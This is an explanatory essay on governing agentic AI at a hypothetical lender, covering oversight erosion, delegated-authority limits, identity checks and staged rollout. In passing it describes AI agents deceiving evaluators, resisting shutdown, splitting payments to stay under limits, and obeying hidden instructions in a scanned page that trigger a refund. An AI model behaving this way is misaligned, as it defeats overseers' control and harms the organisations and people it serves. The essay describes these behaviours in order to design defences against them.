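Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between a model's output, the decision to adopt it and the action that follows. At the lender, the word "refuse" on a screen is an output, the reviewer's acceptance is a decision and the letter is an action. They argue that each needs its own control, and that a system has no governance if it passes the model's text straight to the software that carries it out.

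### From recommendation to payment

Suppose the lender starts with 17 reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each file. In the table, a person "really decides" a file if they read the evidence and form their own view. The figures are invented, and the staffing figures don't include the seconds it takes to click.

| Step | What changes | Files a person really decides | Reviewers needed | Decision the lender should have made |
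|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing yet | 10,000 (100%) | 17 | Approval of the original launch |
| Default acceptance | The screen pre-selects the recommendation, and reviewers read only files that look odd | 3,000 (30%) | 5 | The governance committee accepts or blocks the new screen after a fresh blind comparison |
| Batch approval | One click accepts 50 recommendations, and reviewers open a few | 1,200 (12%) | 2 | Legal staff decide whether these are now automated decisions, and what to tell applicants |
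| Automatic handling of easy cases | Software settles files with very low or very high estimates | 600 (6%) | 1 | The accountable executive approves a new launch, after validation of the tool without reviewers |
| Execution | An agent collects missing papers, decides, pays out and sends letters, and refers a few files to staff | 200 (2%) | A third of one post | The executive or the board grants specific powers, with limits and a way to withdraw them |

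The share of decisions made by people falls by far the most with default acceptance, which looks like a minor change to a screen. Letting the system execute decisions lowers the share by only another four percentage points, but this step is the most likely to be set up as a formal project with a budget and a committee. It deserves that attention because a mistake can now move money before anyone sees it. But by then, people at the lender have already stopped making most of the decisions, without anyone having agreed to that change.

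The lender could prevent this by tying its approval to the share of files that people really decide. It can estimate that share each month from its decision log and a few blind comparisons. If the share falls more than ten percentage points below its level at launch, the approval lapses and the executive has to decide again whether to approve the system.

### Could AI have stayed a tool?

Some researchers have argued that AI should advise but never act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. In the definitions quoted in *Tools versus agents*, both calculate which action would best achieve an aim, given the existing data. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives,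 while an agent carries out the action. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of a tool, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than its users can but does not drive for them.

The advantage of a system that only advises is that a person sees the plan before anything happens. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering might propose two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person who read both properly could reject the first.

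Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would be less capable and less economically valuable than agents. A tool has to wait for a person, who must be paid. At the lender, 17 reviewers cost €85,000 a month, while the third of a post that remains once the system carries out decisions itself costs about €1,700. A lender would need a good reason to keep all 17. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, adds that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its engineers intend this.

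Yoshua Bengio and co-authors revived the case for non-agentic AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worried that highly capable agents could deceive people or resist shutdown to pursue their goals. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without goals of its own. They also suggested using it as a guardrail that would estimate the chance of another system's proposed action causing harm and block the action if that chance is too high.

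The guardrail is a realistic concession, because agents are already in use. But somebody still has to decide what level is too high, just as the lender's credit committee chose 6 per cent. Once somebody attaches a threshold and an automatic response to an estimate, the estimate has effects, even if the model behind it has no goals.

How companies use agents in 2026 mostly supports Gwern's argument about the economics. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, includes company case studies. Dayos, an automation firm, lets an agent resolve 60 per cent of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Stability Solutions,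 which builds data infrastructure, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all of its functions.

Organisations still use advisory tools where mistakes have serious consequences. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, and staff make every decision. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps human approval for shortlists and final selection. These accounts may overstate human control, since both companies have an interest in sounding careful, and the UK employers whose recruitment tools the ICO examined also believed that people were deciding. Still, it is fairly clear that organisations now choose for each task whether to use AI as a "tool" or an "agent", often with the same kind of model. Karnofsky's distinction between the two remains useful for making that choice, though it failed as a forecast or a plan for the whole industry.

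### Governing by delegated authority

An organisation that lets software act has to specify in advance what the software may do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, compares this with hiring an employee, who is given particular duties, access rights and a supervisor. The comparison has limits, because an agent has no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose. Wang (2026), in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, similarly argues that employees bring caution and a stake in the outcome, while an agent has neither unless the organisation builds in a substitute. For example, an employee told to "clear the backlog" would probably hesitate before paying out four million euros on a Sunday.

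Singapore's government launched IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May. The framework is for organisations in any industry and is separate from the financial regulator's guidelines. Its four recommendations are to limit the risks at the outset, make humans meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and give users what they need to act responsibly.

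IMDA considers what actions an agent can take separately from its freedom to choose among them. An agent that plans freely but can only read public web pages can do much less damage than one that follows a fixed procedure but can make payments. IMDA also prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt. An agent told not to use the payment system may still use it unless the software denies it access.

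The World Economic Forum proposes a written record for each use of an agent, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each action with serious consequences, it states whether the action is reversible, who must approve it and where to escalate problems. It also lists the owners and the evidence needed before the agent gets more authority. The US federal guidance on models excludes agentic AI, so a US bank would have to draw up such limits without it.

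A cautious first profile for the lender could look like this, with most files still going to people.

| Action | Agent may do it alone | A person must approve it | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the applicant for missing papers | Up to two messages | Any further message | Asking for medical records |
| Pay out a loan | Up to €5,000, with complete data and an estimate under 3 per cent | All other loans | Payment to an account not in the applicant's name |
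| Refuse a loan | Never | Every refusal | Sending a letter without reasons |
| Contact an employer | Never | Each time, with the applicant's consent | Revealing the applicant's debts |
| Change the cut-off, the limits or its own access | Never | Never | Always |

The lender needs a ceiling for each applicant and one for all payments in a day, as well as a ceiling on each loan. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two purchasing agents that learn to split a budget so that neither reaches its own limit. The lender's agent might similarly pay a €20,000 loan as four loans of €5,000. With a daily total of €250,000, an agent that develops a fault on Saturday morning can pay out at most €500,000 before Monday. The limits also matter legally. Darapaneni and colleagues think courts would probably treat an agent as its deployer's instrument, and they consider a payment that does not exceed its ceiling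 to be within the agent's authority, even if it is based on a false premise.

Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer, set at total salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside the authorisation. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

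### Identity, handovers and withdrawal

Each agent needs an identity so that limits can be applied to it. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and recording it in a central register. The person who authorises an agent should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell identity services for agents, but that these remain specific to each company. An organisation using several of them would still have to keep its own complete list of agents.

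Darapaneni and colleagues show why identity matters with an invented revenue department in India, where three agents handle complaints. A citizen attaches a scanned page containing text that the model can read but people cannot see, which instructs the department to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The first agent includes the instruction in its summary, the second treats the summary as part of the file and requests the refund, and the third can pay it. This can happen without any agent malfunctioning, because each relies on the output of the one before it.

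Their remedy is to let an agent pass on only the powers it holds. The second agent has no power to make payments, so it cannot give the third that power for this task, and the third cannot pay. The record also shows that the instruction came from a document, not an official. A final check compares each action with the powers of the agent about to perform it.

They calculate how much these checks reduce the risk of an unauthorised action. If there is an 8 per cent chance at each handover that an agent requests more authority than the sender holds, the chance of an unauthorised action after *k* handovers without checks is 1 − 0.92^*k*. A check at each handover that stops 95 per cent of these requests reduces the 8 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A check on the final action then stops 90 per cent of the remaining unauthorised actions. The table extends the calculation to the lender's 10,000 applications,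 assuming three handovers for each.

| Controls | After three handovers | After eight handovers | Unauthorised actions a month at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 48.7% | 2,210 |
| Check at each handover | 1.2% | 3.2% | 120 |
| Check at each handover and on the action | 0.1% | 0.3% | 12 |

The percentages are illustrative and assume that each handover is independent, which would be wrong if one attacker controlled the documents at the start. The model is still useful for comparing designs, and it suggests that the lender should first ask whether it needs three agents.

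Darapaneni and colleagues combine such controls in a "governance control plane" with seven functions: setting authority, enforcing it, recording what led to each action, evaluation, monitoring, budgets with automatic stops, and adapting the rules. They want more than one person to approve changes to the control plane's policies, because anyone who takes it over can change every agent's authority.

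The last requirement is being able to withdraw authority. The World Economic Forum wants organisations to test before launch that they can pause an agent, revoke its access and reverse its work. At the lender, the technical steps might take seconds, but finding people to take over would be even harder than after suspending an advisory tool. Only a third of a post would be left for reading files, so the queue would grow by about 330 applications a day. The lender should therefore also decide beforehand at what point it would stop taking applications.

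### Widening authority only on evidence

In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) propose a staged approach for teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. AI helps these teams write searches through large logs of activity. The searches only read data, but they can expose private information, run up large bills or mislead an analyst. The AI therefore proposes a search, and separate software checks it against approved templates and limits before running it. The last column applies the same stages to a loan agent.

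| Stage | What the AI may do in security | Evidence at this stage | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Offline review | Work with made-up data | Design, approved templates, limits on data use | Handles invented applicants |
| 1. Proof of concept | Propose searches in a test environment | Blocked unsafe searches, tests with hidden instructions | Handles old files, some with planted instructions |
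| 2. Shadow mode | Search limited live data under an analyst's oversight | Usefulness, false alarms, time and cost | Proposes actions on live files, while staff decide everything |
| 3. Controlled production | Run approved searches for trained analysts within a budget | Reliability, complete logs, attempts to bypass the rules | Pays small loans under the daily ceiling |
| 4. Help with engineering | Propose changes to templates and tests, for people to review | Test results, rejected changes, ability to undo them | Proposes changes to its procedures, for people to test |

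A review board decides whether to move to the next stage, and stops if, for example, the AI has too much access, the logs are incomplete, costs are unstable or nobody can undo the change. Even at the last stage, the AI cannot disconnect a computer or disable an account, because De La Cruz and colleagues think these actions need separate governance. They present a design and an evaluation plan, but no results from teams that have used the design. Matching the AI's authority to the evidence is a sound idea, but nobody has yet shown that these particular stages prevent harm.

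The lender also has to decide how much evidence is enough. If it wants to be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong account or breaks a limit, it needs about 3,000 payments in a row without such an error. At 50 small loans a day, that takes two months. It takes much longer to learn whether the agent lent to the right people, since borrowers may take a year or more to default. After two months without an error, the lender could reasonably let the agent send more payments, but that record would not justify letting it judge riskier applicants.

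An agent that performs well in testing may perform worse in use. The World Economic Forum warns that test environments cannot reproduce all the complexity of live operation, and that an agent may behave deceptively during evaluation. An agent's authority should therefore be as easy to reduce as to increase. The lender could automatically halve the daily ceiling after any payment that breaks the rules, and require a signature to restore it.

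### What reviewers do instead

As the agent takes on more work, reviewers approve fewer individual files. Suppose the lender reaches the execution step but keeps four reviewers, who together have 480 hours a month.

- The 200 files that the agent refers to them take 40 hours.
- A random 5 per cent of the other 9,800 files, read without seeing the agent's decision, takes 98 hours.
- Objections from one in twenty of the 4,000 refused applicants take 67 hours.

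That leaves about 275 hours for setting limits and responding to incidents. Setting limits means studying results by district and loan size, then proposing a different ceiling or that the agent stop handling a type of case. During an incident, the reviewer on call pauses the agent, uses the log to find every action since the fault began and works out which ones the lender can reverse. Reversing a payment in the database does not recover the money, and a corrected letter does little to help an applicant who sold their van after being refused.

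The blind sample also keeps reviewers in practice. IMDA's framework treats the loss of such skills as a risk to business continuity.

Human approvals are still needed when a system can act, and they remain vulnerable to automation bias. The World Economic Forum notes that agents can act faster than people can review and that reviewers' attention fades over time. It suggests rotating approvers and testing them on cases with known answers. IMDA recommends tracking override rates and response times, and refusing an action by default if no supervisor can be reached. Default refusal is especially valuable because it removes the incentive to approve actions without proper review at night. Override rates are as ambiguous for agents as for advisory tools, so the lender should still plant errors to test whether approvers catch them.

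### Is this still human control?

The objection is that this approach abandons human control while still being called governance. When an agent refuses someone, no human has considered their case. The executives who set the agent's limits never see the unusual fact that should change a particular decision, and it becomes even harder to say who made that decision. On this view, the lender should hire the other thirteen reviewers or stop using the tool.

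Supporters reply that control belongs where people can exercise it. A committee can decide in an afternoon that no agent may pay out more than €5,000, and software will enforce that limit every time, whereas four reviewers cannot properly read 10,000 files a month. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

The reply is convincing for payments, where the worst outcomes mostly depend on how much money goes to whom, and people can set limits on both in advance. It is much weaker for refusals, because the agent could wrongly refuse the van buyer even while using the right data, staying within its authority and keeping a perfect log. Limits on authority prevent unpermitted actions but do not ensure that permitted ones are correct. Darapaneni and colleagues concede a version of this point. In their model, an agent's interpretation of its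 goal drifts in 34 per cent of tasks after eight handovers, and none of their checks on authority reduces that figure.

The lender should therefore keep refusals with people until its blind samples show that the agent wrongly refuses fewer applicants than properly staffed reviewers do. Even then, it should let any refused applicant reach a person. It also has to monitor how managers change the agent's limits. If they double the daily ceiling whenever the agent reaches it, they are again accepting a default option, this time for thousands of loans at once.
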